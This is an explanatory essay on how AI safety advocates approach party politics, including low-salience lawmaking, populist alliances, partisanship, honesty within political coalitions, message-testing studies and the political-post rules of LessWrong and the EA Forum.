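Another reader had pointed out that being tough on a rival does not rule out agreements. Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and a Republican president could do the same with China if the deal served American interests and inspectors could verify it. Such a deal could offer a way out of the race, but advocates would at some point have to tell Republicans that safety may mean slowing down.

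### Keeping bills out of the news

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias noticed in 2021 that Congress, which most people considered deadlocked, kept passing substantial laws that hardly anyone had heard of. Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* gives examples from three presidencies, including a $305 billion transport law under Barack Obama and a package under Donald Trump that put $35 billion into clean energy research and reduced the use of hydrofluorocarbons. Republicans voted for that package partly because nobody called it a climate bill.

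Their explanation is that members of Congress behave differently when voters are watching. If a popular bill is well known, passing it makes the president look successful, so an opposition senator who supports it may face a challenger in her next primary. If few people have heard of the bill, she can support it because she likes what it does, and take credit for it at home. The theory builds on Frances Lee's finding that the parties divide more when a president takes a position.

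On this view, advocates should explain the subject to congressional staff, help interested members draft bills and ask the president not to get involved. They should avoid hashtag campaigns and never describe a bill as a victory for one party. Bazelon and Yglesias admit this is hard for many groups because donors like to see activity.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the examples suggest. *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, in the student journal Brown Political Review, points out that cause and effect may run the other way, with some bills getting little attention because nobody disagrees about them. The 2021 infrastructure law passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite heavy news coverage. The examples also leave out bills that failed quietly. Most bills die in Congress without a vote, and the public never hears of most of them.

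In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht gives a different reason for avoiding attention. He thinks that once voters care about AI, their general mood will decide AI policy. If they worry about AI and jobs, for instance, they will blame AI for unemployment from any cause. That may not matter for a simple measure such as redistributing money, which needs public pressure to pass at all. But Leicht believes rules for the most advanced models must be precise, and that a slightly wrong rule can do more harm than none. A clumsy rule might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less control over them.

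Safety advocates helped to interest Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in AI risk, and Leicht cites the resulting bill as a warning. He considers it incoherent and almost certain to fail, and says that even people who might have supported it defend it only as a way to send a message. He would have given left-wing politicians workable ideas before they needed something to say about AI.

Companies can also take advantage when advocates avoid publicity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the safety community worked behind the scenes for years and left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling. *Frankensteins Bills*, a thesis on American legislation, found that heavier lobbying was associated with more provisions that strayed from a bill's stated purpose, but only on subjects that got little public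 attention. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a bill passed with little publicity may contain provisions its sponsors did not want.

Leicht replies that safety advocates today are well funded and well connected, unlike the small charities that once fought tobacco companies. He also thinks the industry has good reason to compromise with them, since populists will demand something much worse if it refuses. But this threat only works if populists are already vocal, so advocates who work quietly depend on other people to attract attention.

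Advocates may also have little time left to stay out of party politics. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* describes public interest in AI as completely different from six months earlier, and the midterm exit poll also suggested a change. AI as a whole is no longer obscure, although a technical clause in a long bill still might be.

### Left and right against the companies

Some advocates want to use the public's anger rather than wait for it to pass. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is inevitable, so safety advocates should work with grassroots activists and accept some ideological discomfort. It cites the Civil Rights Act as an example of a movement forcing a conservative president to act. Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act in 1964, is hard to describe as a conservative. But the act does show that a bitterly contested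 bill can pass with majorities of both parties, at least when the parties overlapped more than they do now.

A populist alliance on AI has already won once, when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Country musicians, Republican governors, safety advocates and listeners to Steve Bannon's show had all opposed it. Leicht accepts that public anger is effective at blocking proposals. Passing a law is harder because its supporters have to agree on what it should say, while opponents can reject a proposal for different reasons.

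The members of this alliance probably would not agree about the risk of extinction. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The study concludes that campaigners should talk about everyday harms because this would create public demand for wider rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

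That may happen, but the test did not measure what kind of law people would accept. Someone who joins a campaign to protect her job may be satisfied with a law that protects jobs but leaves dangerous models untested. The public may also be hard to mobilise, since Battiston and colleagues found that political statements about AI generally made people less willing to take political action.

Others worry that anger about AI will turn violent. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) observes that the people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to be those who know a lot about it. It reports that Ron Gibson, a local councillor in Indiana who had approved a data centre, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Very few people who oppose data centres would do anything like this, but a movement that presents its opponents as enemies of humanity has a particular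 duty to discourage the few who might.

### Taking a side

*Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025) argues that effective altruists underestimate the drawbacks of their nonpartisan habits. A few politicians probably have more influence over AI than anyone else, yet the movement hardly discusses them in public. Newcomers see that senior figures do not discuss politics and conclude that it does not matter. Researchers avoid political questions because most donors want to fund nonpartisan work or can legally fund nothing else. People in the movement also miss out on government jobs, which often go to those who worked on a campaign. As a result, the essay says, the Trump administration's deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025 surprised most of the movement.

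The essay's conclusion is milder than its title. It argues that most effective altruists should remain nonpartisan, but that some should discuss politicians by name without claiming to speak for the movement. It also recommends that people who care about existential risk work openly inside each party, as companies and the cryptocurrency industry have people do for their own causes. It acknowledges that the movement leans heavily to one side politically but offers no solution.

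Some readers wanted to go much further. One wrote that stopping Trump was the most important task in the world and that nobody could coherently support both him and effective altruism. Another had estimated before the 2024 election that a Kamala Harris presidency would mean about $16 billion more in foreign aid than a second Trump term. By that estimate, raising her chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point would have added $16 million in expected aid. Sceptics replied that the movement's main funder was already one of the ten largest donors in that election. They doubted that more money would have changed the result, and thought it would have antagonised Trump. Nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a point in a presidential race, so the calculation depends almost entirely on guesswork.

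One reader of the second-cause essay argued for joining the left. He said that people who feared AI but distrusted the left had gone to work for AI companies and helped them race, and that they would have been warier of the profit motive if they had belonged to the left. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and so rejects the idea that it could be powerful enough to be dangerous. He added that Republicans would stay in power until at least 2028.

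*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, written after Carrick Flynn's defeat in Oregon, opposes running any candidates and recommends influencing current officials instead. That would avoid an expensive public failure like Flynn's. But an official with other priorities is more likely than an elected advocate to drop AI safety when it becomes inconvenient.

### When parties outbid each other

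Party competition can push both parties in the same direction, as it did on air pollution in 1970, although most arguments against partisanship assume it will push them apart. Salon's *Nixon's Environmental Bandwagon* (2016) cites polls in which the share of Americans who considered air pollution a serious problem rose from 28% in 1965 to 69% in 1970. President Richard Nixon privately had little sympathy for environmentalists, but he expected to face Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator known for his work on pollution, in the 1972 election and did not want to concede the issue.

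Muskie proposed modest changes to the existing law in December 1969. Two months later Nixon proposed a stronger bill with national air quality standards. Muskie's subcommittee responded with tighter deadlines, stricter standards and a rule that carmakers cut pollution from new vehicles by 90% within six years. The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0. Nixon did not invite Muskie to the signing ceremony. He had considered a veto because of the rules for carmakers, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), but his aides persuaded him to sign the law and try to amend it later.

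*The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) calls the competition between Nixon and Muskie an arms race, and cites other scholars who think the law was stricter than either man would have liked. Nixon had told an aide not to try to "out-clean" Muskie. But when voters want more of something, each politician can gain by offering slightly more than his rival, and both can end up offering more than either would have alone. Emissions of six common pollutants fell by 68% between 1970 and 2013 while the economy more than tripled, although the act was not the only reason for the fall.

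This contest happened in unusual conditions. Few voters wanted dirtier air, so politicians had little to gain by opposing cleaner air. In a 1971 poll for the White House, 79% of people called air and water pollution very important, about as many as said so of crime or inflation. Daniels and colleagues found that senators wrote many of the key provisions in closed meetings, and a member of Muskie's staff recalled very little influence from lobbyists. The Clean Air Act is therefore better evidence for combining public competition with private drafting than for open conflict.

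AI in 2026 met some of these conditions. Majorities of both parties put safety before innovation, and neither party had a clear lead on the issue, so either could have gained by proposing stronger safety policies than the other. But Trump had chosen to compete with China on the speed of AI development, and donors who wanted light regulation were funding campaigns in both parties. For the parties to compete on safety, there would probably need to be a Republican leader who feared losing votes over AI more than losing those donors.

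Public contest also has value whether or not it produces stricter laws. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but they have no special authority on how long a cancer patient should wait for a new drug so that everyone else is safer. Societies have to decide who will bear such burdens, and in a democracy the parties offer competing answers and voters choose. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that "decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room", and complains that the industry has turned up organised at every stage while the public has not.

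Leicht takes this objection to quiet lawmaking seriously, but replies that elected representatives are entitled to work out a solution first and let voters judge it at the next election. His reply is fair for a law that a later Congress could repeal, but less convincing if quiet negotiation fails to prevent a catastrophe, since voters might not get the chance to punish anyone for it.

### One bill, five strategies

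Suppose advocates want a federal law requiring the largest AI developers to let outside auditors test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Fairly similar proposals already exist. Large majorities of both parties in the Maryland survey supported government audits, and the companies that signed Trump's accord voluntarily accepted external auditors. From January 2027, the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or an override of his veto.

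| Strategy | What advocates do | If it works | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | Ask for audits and nothing else | Republicans can support audits without endorsing a left-wing package | Unions and other groups see nothing in it for them and stay away |
| Both parties | Find a Republican sponsor who talks about Chinese theft and a Democrat who talks about accountability | Enough Republicans join, and Trump has a reason to sign | The sponsors weaken the audits until both can accept them |
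| Low salience | Add a short clause to the annual defence bill | It passes with hardly any debate | Lobbyists insert an exemption that nobody notices |
| Populist alliance | Combine audits with protection for jobs and children | Public anger outweighs the companies' money | Congress keeps the other measures and drops the audits |
| Open partisanship | Persuade Democrats to promise audits in the 2028 campaign | A Democratic president signs a strict law in 2029 | Republicans come to oppose audits and later repeal them |

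The choice between a quiet bill and a partisan campaign depends heavily on how soon the danger might come. In an invented example, a quiet bill has a 30% chance of passing in 2027 and would do one unit of good, while a partisan campaign has a 50% chance of producing a stricter law in 2029 that would do two units. The quiet bill is then worth 0.3 units on average. The partisan campaign is worth 1 unit on average if the danger comes after 2029 and nothing if it comes before. Advocates who had to choose should prefer the quiet bill only if they think there is more than a 70% chance that the danger will come before the partisan law.

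The risk of repeal changes this result. If there is a 50% chance that Republicans would repeal the partisan law before it was needed, the law is worth only 0.5 units even when the danger comes late. The quiet bill would then be the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of early danger above 40%. Real advocates do not know any of these numbers, and different groups can pursue different strategies at once. But people who disagree only about whether dangerous AI will arrive within two years or in twenty can have good reasons to choose different tactics.

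The answer also depends on who holds power. No federal audit law can pass in 2027 or 2028 without Republican votes, so open partisanship is a poor way to get one before 2029. But Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in California and New York, and both states have passed AI safety laws. An advocate there can work mainly with one party and still win, although Republicans in Washington may notice which party passed the law.

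Advocates may not be able to prevent polarisation. Some expect AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, because voters will be paying attention to it. If they are right, discipline can only delay polarisation, and advocates should use the delay to pass whatever they can. If division depends more on who speaks and how, discipline and Republican champions could keep the cause from becoming partisan for many years. The earlier cases offer some support for both views. Pathogen research became partisan because of a pandemic that its critics had not caused, while the Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously despite plenty of public attention.

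Advocates who cannot settle this question have one general reason to start out nonpartisan: they can take a side later if necessary, but if they campaign against a party, they will struggle to win back its trust. *Politics is an EA blindspot* accepts that staying neutral keeps options open but worries that people value this too highly. Advocates who keep waiting for a better moment to take a side may miss the chance to influence important decisions.

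## What do political alliances do to honesty?

Advocates who want a law need legislators to sponsor it, donors to fund the campaign and other groups to support it, so they have reason not to annoy any of them. An advocate might begin by leaving an awkward fact about an ally out of a speech. Newcomers won't learn the fact from the speech, and after giving it many times, the advocate may come to believe its flattering account of the ally.

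Nobody seems to have measured how often political alliances affect honesty among people who work on AI risk. Raymond Arnold's *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025) describes the problem in detail. Arnold helps run LessWrong, a rationalist forum where "epistemics" means how well people form and check their beliefs. He wants a powerful political bloc that would stop anyone from building dangerously powerful AI, but he fears that the usual ways of building one would destroy the rationalists' habit of criticising each other openly. He wrote that organisers had already raised a lot of money for candidates over the previous year, mostly by circulating documents and messaging thousands of people privately.

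A bloc that wins power can still fail to achieve its purpose. Arnold imagines regulators who spend their time trading favours, and trusted experts who are wrong about which limits on AI would work. An agency that starts out sound might be unable to adapt 20 years later. Allies might settle for a law that only looks like the one the bloc wanted. He compares this to how environmentalists opposed nuclear power and, in his view, made things worse. Members are more likely to notice such mistakes if they are still willing to criticise their own side.

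### Allies who do not criticise one another

Arnold describes "mutual reputation alliances", in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults, usually without discussing the arrangement. He thinks these alliances do more damage than outsiders expect because people don't notice the missing criticism unless they look for it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate keeps his word. Ten people have worked closely with the candidate. Each has a 10% chance of having had a bad experience with him if he is honest, and a 40% chance if he is dishonest. The donor asks around and hears no complaints.

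- If all ten people speak freely, the chance of hearing no complaints is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for an honest candidate and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for a dishonest one. The donor should now be 98% confident that he is honest.
- If people with a complaint keep it to themselves nine times out of ten, the chance of hearing nothing is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for an honest candidate and 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, for a dishonest one. The donor should be only 58% confident.

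A donor who does not know about the alliance will still be 98% confident, although nobody has lied to her.

Fear has much the same effect as loyalty. Powerful people can punish critics, for instance by threatening to sue for libel. The people who know most about a candidate's character have usually worked with him, and they may talk only if the listener promises to keep the source secret. A listener who agrees now has a secret to protect and may become more careful about what she says. Arnold argues that this is how the pressure spreads from politicians to the people who are supposed to judge them.

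Money attracts a different kind of dishonesty. Before Bankman-Fried's FTX collapsed in 2022, Arnold heard people say openly that anyone could get free money by claiming to care about the right causes. A candidate can easily say "I believe in AI safety" without meaning it, so a donor learns very little from hearing it.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone asked why advocates couldn't give up a little integrity to win power while the world was at stake, then recover it afterwards. One reply used an old thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. He might accept one pill, but he would then object less to taking a second. Someone who is slightly dishonest to win an election may likewise object less to being dishonest the next time.

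This argument does not hold for every small compromise, since plenty of people tell polite lies and remain reliable on important matters. It is more convincing for a permanent bloc, which will face the same temptation at every election. Arnold is much less worried about a single political campaign, after which people go back to their other work.

### Evaluators, commitments and markets

Arnold mainly proposes that some people in the bloc act as independent evaluators. They would investigate candidates privately while fundraising was still quiet, because rivals could exploit an early announcement. Afterwards they would publish their findings, keeping what they had observed separate from what they concluded. They would also report on each cause separately, so that a donor who cared about AI but not veganism could still use their work. Some would watch the bloc itself for signs of decline.

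He wants these evaluators to work as individuals, since members of an organisation share a reputation and feel pressure not to embarrass their colleagues. He believed this had happened at Open Philanthropy, though he was relying on what he had heard. He also wants other people to do the fundraising, because someone who has spent a month persuading hundreds of people to support a candidate will find it hard to tell them she was wrong about him.

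One reader asked who would check the evaluators. Arnold answered that anyone could read their published reports or become an evaluator, and that the system only had to be good enough to make large-scale donations worthwhile. But the reports would appear after donors had spent their money, and an evaluator might have to leave out the most damaging evidence to protect its source.

Another reader thought much of the work could be public from the start, as it is at PolitiFact, which checks politicians' claims and tracks their promises. The comparison made Arnold more worried, because he had the impression that PolitiFact had started out fairly neutral and become partisan. A legislator's record is also hard to score, since a member of the minority party may pass nothing all year and still persuade several colleagues to support a later bill.

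Arnold also wants commitments that are hard to fake. A candidate who has made many public promises about AI will look bad if she breaks them, whereas a private assurance leaves no record. Organisations can go further and adopt rules that make it hard for them to abandon their principles. His example is OpenAI's nonprofit structure. He thinks the company still betrayed its principles, but that the structure made doing so slow and difficult.

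Readers doubted that broken promises hurt politicians much, but one offered a British counterexample. Before the 2010 election, Liberal Democrat candidates pledged to vote against higher university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition government that roughly tripled the fees, and at the next election the party fell from 57 seats to 8. Voters also disliked the coalition's spending cuts, so the broken pledge may explain only part of the loss.

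Arnold admitted that he did not know how much weight a public statement deserved. He had given it some because, in December 2025, few politicians seemed willing to say on record that AI could threaten humanity's survival. By the following September, members of both parties were talking about extinction, so a candidate who does so now reveals less about herself.

His last proposal is prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if, within five years, a candidate breaks a promise to support safety audits. If it trades at 30 cents, traders think the chance of a broken promise is about 30%. An evaluator who often predicted broken promises correctly would earn a reputation, and donors could then trust her judgement of a new candidate without knowing her sources.

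Somebody would still have to decide whether a politician had broken a vague promise, and traders would have to wait years for their money. A market on someone's honesty might also provoke a libel suit, and Arnold did not know how the law would treat such a market. One reader suggested having a separate organisation hold the money for legal defence, so that the person making the claim would not be worth suing.

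None of these remedies helps if the members of the bloc want incompatible things. A reader pointed out that two sincere and careful people could hope for such different futures that an AI one considered a success would be a catastrophe to the other. He mentioned the Sierra Club, an environmental group that fought internally over immigration after a major donor made his support depend on its position on the issue. He thought the group then became a general left-wing organisation and lost conservatives. Another reader warned that a small party in New Zealand had won little support by appealing to good reasoning. Arnold replied that he was not proposing such a party. He wanted people who already shared political goals to coordinate, mostly by supporting ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

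### Arnold's two donations

Arnold donated to both Carrick Flynn and Alex Bores. He felt uneasy about the Flynn donation at the time and would not have defended it publicly. The reasoning he had heard was circular: Flynn was an effective altruist, so it would be good to have him in office. Arnold was much more confident about giving Bores $7,000, the legal maximum for a primary and a general election combined.

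| Arnold's test | Flynn (2022) | Bores (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Has he made a difference in office? | He had never held office | He had passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act |
| Has he said publicly what he wants to do? | Yes, on pandemics | Yes, on AI |
| Has someone reliable checked his character? | Not that Arnold had heard | Arnold did not trust Bores's supporters to have done so |

Both men therefore failed the test that matters most to Arnold's argument about alliances. The difference between them was that Bores had passed a safety law. This was a sensible reason to prefer him, since a legislator who has passed one such law can probably pass another. But an independent evaluator might have helped most with Flynn. A local newspaper reported how rarely he had voted, which donors in other states could easily have missed.

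A record of passing laws will also become easier to fake if donors reward it. An ambitious legislator who saw how much money Bores's law had attracted might sponsor a safety bill to attract money too. That motive would do no harm if the bill was good, because the public would still get the law. The danger is a weak bill with "AI safety" in its title, which donors would need someone with technical knowledge to tell from a good one.

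Both men lost their primaries, so neither donation tested whether a candidate would keep his promises. A prediction market on Bores's conduct in Congress would have had to refund all bets. Scott Wiener, whose record Arnold also cites, enters the House in January 2027, and his conduct there will be a better test.

### Staying quiet to protect AI safety

Some people think LessWrong should avoid a few subjects because controversy there could damage AI safety. They argued about this in 2021, after a user posted a review of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and social class that is notorious for its claims about race.

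One reader wanted LessWrong to ban posts about the book. He could not remember any other post on the forum with as much potential for backlash. He estimated that his rule would affect fewer than five posts a year, far fewer than the existing norm against politics, and would not require anyone to lie. He had come into alignment research through LessWrong, so he thought its reputation mattered to the field.

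His main opponent argued that the ban would make AI more dangerous. AI safety needs people who question accepted views and can stand criticism. Such people are often frustrated that they cannot discuss controversial subjects elsewhere, so some join LessWrong. They then learn about AI risk, and a few make it their career. If the forum became as cautious as everywhere else, fewer would come. He said he would change his mind if a survey of people who had left showed that controversial posts had driven many of them away.

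Both sides offered only anecdotes as evidence. One reader had joined for the reason this argument describes. The man who wanted the ban had stayed because people there argued well about any subject. Neither anecdote is evidence about people who read one offensive post and never returned.

Zack Davis, a longtime LessWrong writer, objected to this kind of caution more generally in a reply to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had defended it. Davis argued that people who avoid true but embarrassing statements damage the reasoning their field depends on. Because facts are connected, members of a forum that cannot discuss *The Bell Curve* may also become nervous about how to define and measure intelligence, a question that anyone worried about smarter-than-human AI has to consider.

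Silence probably does less harm when people know about it. If LessWrong announced a ban on one book, readers would understand that the lack of posts about it meant nothing, just as the donor could correct her estimate if she knew that people were hiding complaints. Informal pressure is worse for reasoning because readers may mistake silence for agreement. It is also harder to limit, since nobody has to say which subjects it covers. A short public list of banned subjects would therefore do less harm than Davis's argument suggests, though it might attract the attention its supporters hoped to avoid.

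### Should advocates soften their warnings?

For years, many effective altruists who feared extinction from AI talked publicly about "catastrophic" risks or nearer harms instead, because they thought officials would laugh at anything stronger. Some hoped this would gradually widen the Overton window, the range of opinions people consider respectable, until they could say what they believed.

Critics within the movement reply that nobody can predict public opinion well enough to make a weaker claim today as preparation for a stronger one in three years. An advocate who tries this has to guess how journalists will report the weaker claim, how opponents will use it and how people will react to one another. People remember the few cases where such a plan seemed to work and forget the many that led nowhere. Nobody can show that the plan has failed, either, because an advocate can always say that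 it is too early to speak plainly.

One of the critics' examples is "Defund the police", a slogan from the American protests of 2020. Some activists hoped that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Republicans instead attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and moderate reform became harder to defend. One reader objected that many people who used the slogan meant it, so they were being honest and had no hidden strategy. An outsider often cannot tell whether someone meant the slogan or used it as a tactic.

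The critics' main example is the effective altruism movement's caution in talking about AI. After the release of ChatGPT, prominent people outside the movement began warning of extinction without any careful preparation, and the public listened. The critics argue that the years of caution had mostly changed how effective altruists talked and left them badly prepared to make their own case. They accept that the movement also gained credibility in those years. Without it, officials might have ignored the same warnings in 2023, though there is no way to test this.

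This argument is strong against plans that depend on a long chain of reactions, but much weaker when an advocate knows her audience and quickly learns whether she was right, as when she negotiates the wording of a bill with a senator's staff. It is also not a reason to avoid clear or memorable language. Some advocates explain how companies make AI models with the phrase "grown, not crafted", which is simpler than a technical description and still true.

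The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has chosen to be blunt. In 2024 it said it wanted governments to stop development of the most advanced AI, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a politician is more likely to take a warning seriously if the advocate states it calmly as a sensible concern than if she seems embarrassed by it. His evidence comes mostly from his own conversations, so it has the same limits as AE Studio's account of its meetings with Republicans.

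Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that working as a moderate is good for his own thinking. He spends most of his time on fairly cheap precautions that AI companies might agree to, rather than on campaigns for a halt. His audience is therefore company staff, who he says know the subject well and will notice his mistakes. Someone campaigning for a halt mostly addresses politicians and the public, who are less likely to catch an error and whose attention is harder to get.

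Shlegeris concedes that moderates may become too friendly to the companies. This is a serious problem because someone who needs a company's cooperation could easily join the sort of alliance Arnold describes. Company staff will correct a moderate who misunderstands how they train a model, but they have less reason to correct one who thinks too highly of their employer. Shlegeris's argument is therefore convincing on technical questions but weak on whether the companies deserve trust.

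Bluntness can mislead people too. The title of the MIRI book is honest coming from Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe it. Anthropic's head of alignment research, who estimates the risk at more than 10%, would be exaggerating if he repeated it. A movement that adopted the title as its slogan would pressure such people to sound more certain than they are. Arnold was wary of a LessWrong post that gathered statements of support for the book, because he thinks such posts are attempts to change what members feel free to say.

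Advocates can ask for modest policies without hiding more drastic beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can ask a senator to support safety audits and also explain why she would prefer a complete halt to AI development. The senator may find her alarming, but he will not later discover that she misled him.

### Which warnings make people act?

Extinction seems to be an unusually poor way to get the public involved. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which a technology founder wrote for LessWrong, participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plans in advance. These were some of the scores:

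| Harm from AI | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores appear to be relative to the most effective message, so a score of 14 does not mean 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This suggests some of their willingness was genuine, but the figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show which message produced the signatures. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that were already happening.

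Existential risk also came last in the earlier message test on 1,063 people, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025). The paper offers three explanations, which the LessWrong essay summarises. People push away thoughts of their own death, they find it hard to imagine change that keeps accelerating, and a story in which everyone dies gives them nobody to rescue. These explanations are plausible, but a low score does not show which is right. Some participants may simply have thought extinction unlikely.

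The founder also compares a London march with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the march in February 2026, which PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to advanced AI, called the largest AI safety protest to date. At about the same time, the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. This comparison adds little to the trial's evidence, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching and the townspeople were asking for something their local officials could grant.

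The trial has its own limits. Social Change Lab's director warned in the funding proposal for the trial, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign. Responses also changed with the news. Anger about child safety rose during a week when the press reported that people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images. The trial predates the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of summer 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote. Americans may also respond differently from the British.

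An organisation seeking signatures from the British public therefore has good reason to begin with present harms. The trial is much less useful for deciding what to tell legislators. The same essay reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators can ask questions at a meeting, and those who agree can act immediately.

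The results also give nobody a reason to misrepresent their motives. A campaigner who fears extinction can truthfully tell people about a data centre's water use if she has checked the facts. But if she lets them think water is her main concern, they may feel used when they learn otherwise, and her opponents will have an incentive to tell them. She could avoid this by explaining her reasons early.

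The trial does not show how many supporters she would lose by doing that. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe do not reduce concern about present harms, which suggests that most people would still care about the water, though they might prefer to campaign with someone else. A campaign could find out by telling a random half of its new recruits at the first meeting and counting how many from each half came back.

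## How do online forums handle political discussion?

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum both allow posts about party politics, but moderators keep most of them off the front page. The moderators want regular members to be able to discuss an election without attracting people who want to discuss nothing else. This has become harder as more politicians have formed opinions about AI.

### The rules on LessWrong

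People can write about almost anything on LessWrong. Every post starts on its author's personal blog, and a moderator may then promote it to the frontpage. Promoted posts should explain rather than campaign, and should still be worth reading years later. The homepage leaves out personal posts unless a reader changes a setting, but an author's subscribers hear about everything the author publishes.

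If the comments on a personal post become heated or political, moderators can keep them out of the homepage's feed of recent discussion. The moderators have said they do not oppose such arguments but would rather they not be the first thing newcomers see. They rarely take anything down, and when they do, the author can still read the text.

Moderators have disagreed about what the frontpage rule is for. Some wanted to judge posts only by whether they would stay relevant, which would exclude most election coverage without treating politics as a special case. One thought politics caused enough trouble to need its own rule. Such a rule might exclude a careful essay on why senators vote with their party, even if the essay would stay relevant.

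Before the presidential election of 2020 the moderators went further. *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* warned that posts about the election might disappear from the homepage, from recent discussion and even from the full list of posts. It borrowed a comparison from an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, who likened election-year politics to a swarm of locusts. The swarm is too big to defeat, but it is temporary, so people can protect a few places until it has gone. The notice gave three reasons:

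- Political examples make it harder for people to agree on a general point, because they start arguing about the example.
- Political discussion attracts the wrong people. Members who care mostly about reasoning and a little about politics start talking politics with one another. This draws in people who care 60% about reasoning and 40% about politics, and the forum may keep drifting.
- Political discussion drives away the right people, including those who find it dull and those who fear for their reputation.

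Readers disagreed about whether LessWrong had ever banned politics. A moderator thought there had basically been a ban during the 2016 election, before the site had personal blogs. Someone else remembered an unwritten norm that members followed voluntarily, rather than a firm ban, and found some election talk in the archives. Another reader searched for an earlier swarm to study and found very little.

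Another reader asked for a public list of the posts that moderators hid, to see whether the rule had worked or the expected crowd of political posters had gone elsewhere. This was a good request, because the forum would have been quiet if the rule was working, but also if nobody had planned to post about the election.

In early 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that the site had discouraged discussion of US politics for many years but stopped four or five years earlier, as politics became more relevant to many members' goals. The site still keeps most political posts off its frontpage unless the author works hard to make them timeless and nonpartisan. Some members had evidently not noticed the change in policy. Habryka made the comment in an argument that began when one of them asked people not to imply that LessWrong readers would naturally prefer one American party.

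In the same discussion, a reader said that nobody should be able to tell from Habryka's comments which party he preferred. Habryka disagreed, because he thought it was better for people to be open about their views and try hard to be fair. He said that systematically hiding political opinions would be bad conduct.

### An exception for COVID-19

The pandemic strained the rules more than the election did. LessWrong published many posts about COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, until people complained that it was hard to talk about anything else. In May, the moderators mostly stopped promoting these posts. From December they made an exception for Zvi Mowshowitz and put his weekly updates on the frontpage.

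In the comments on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a LessWrong post from early 2021, a reader objected that the site's rules now applied to everyone except "the gold-star club members". Mowshowitz had insulted the mayor of New York and called for an end to the World Health Organization in his updates, while calmer posts by other people stayed on personal blogs.

The moderators admitted the updates broke the frontpage rules. They had asked Mowshowitz to tone down the most political passages, but one moderator thought requiring him to write neutrally would take far more of his time and might make him stop writing. They made an exception because they believed many members had no other good source of information and could fall ill as a result.

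Relaxing the rule was reasonable for a dangerous virus, but it is an awkward precedent for a forum concerned with existential risk. The moderators did it when the subject became urgent, which is also when people are most likely to be angry and want someone to blame. If a member thinks that AI could kill everyone within a few years, every AI bill looks like a case for the same exception.

### The rules on the EA Forum

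The EA Forum wrote its policy on political posts during a presidential campaign. The policy doesn't ban posts for being political, but it leaves some in a "Personal Blog" category that does not appear on the homepage. These include posts for or against a candidate, posts that neutrally ask what people think of a candidate (since the answers will mostly be advocacy), and posts on policies with little connection to effective altruism's main causes. Posts that can appear on the homepage include those on a general method for scoring any candidate and those on policies that directly concern a main cause, such as a campaign for more foreign aid.

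The moderators also reserve the right to make exceptions, such as if the "Destroy Human Civilization" party were leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

The two sets of rules would probably treat these invented posts as follows:

| Post | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| A method for scoring any candidate on AI | Frontpage, if it will stay useful after the election | Frontpage |
| "Vote for Smith, because she will regulate AI" | Personal blog | Personal blog |
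| What a proposed law on safety audits would do | Frontpage only if it is nonpartisan and will outlast the news | Frontpage |
| Smith's views on gun rights | Personal blog | Personal blog |

A reader complained that the EA Forum had no official list of main causes, so nobody could tell how closely a political post had to relate to one. Some people also believe their cause depends on much broader political change. Someone who thinks capitalism makes factory farming inevitable, for example, would say that economic policy is directly about animals.

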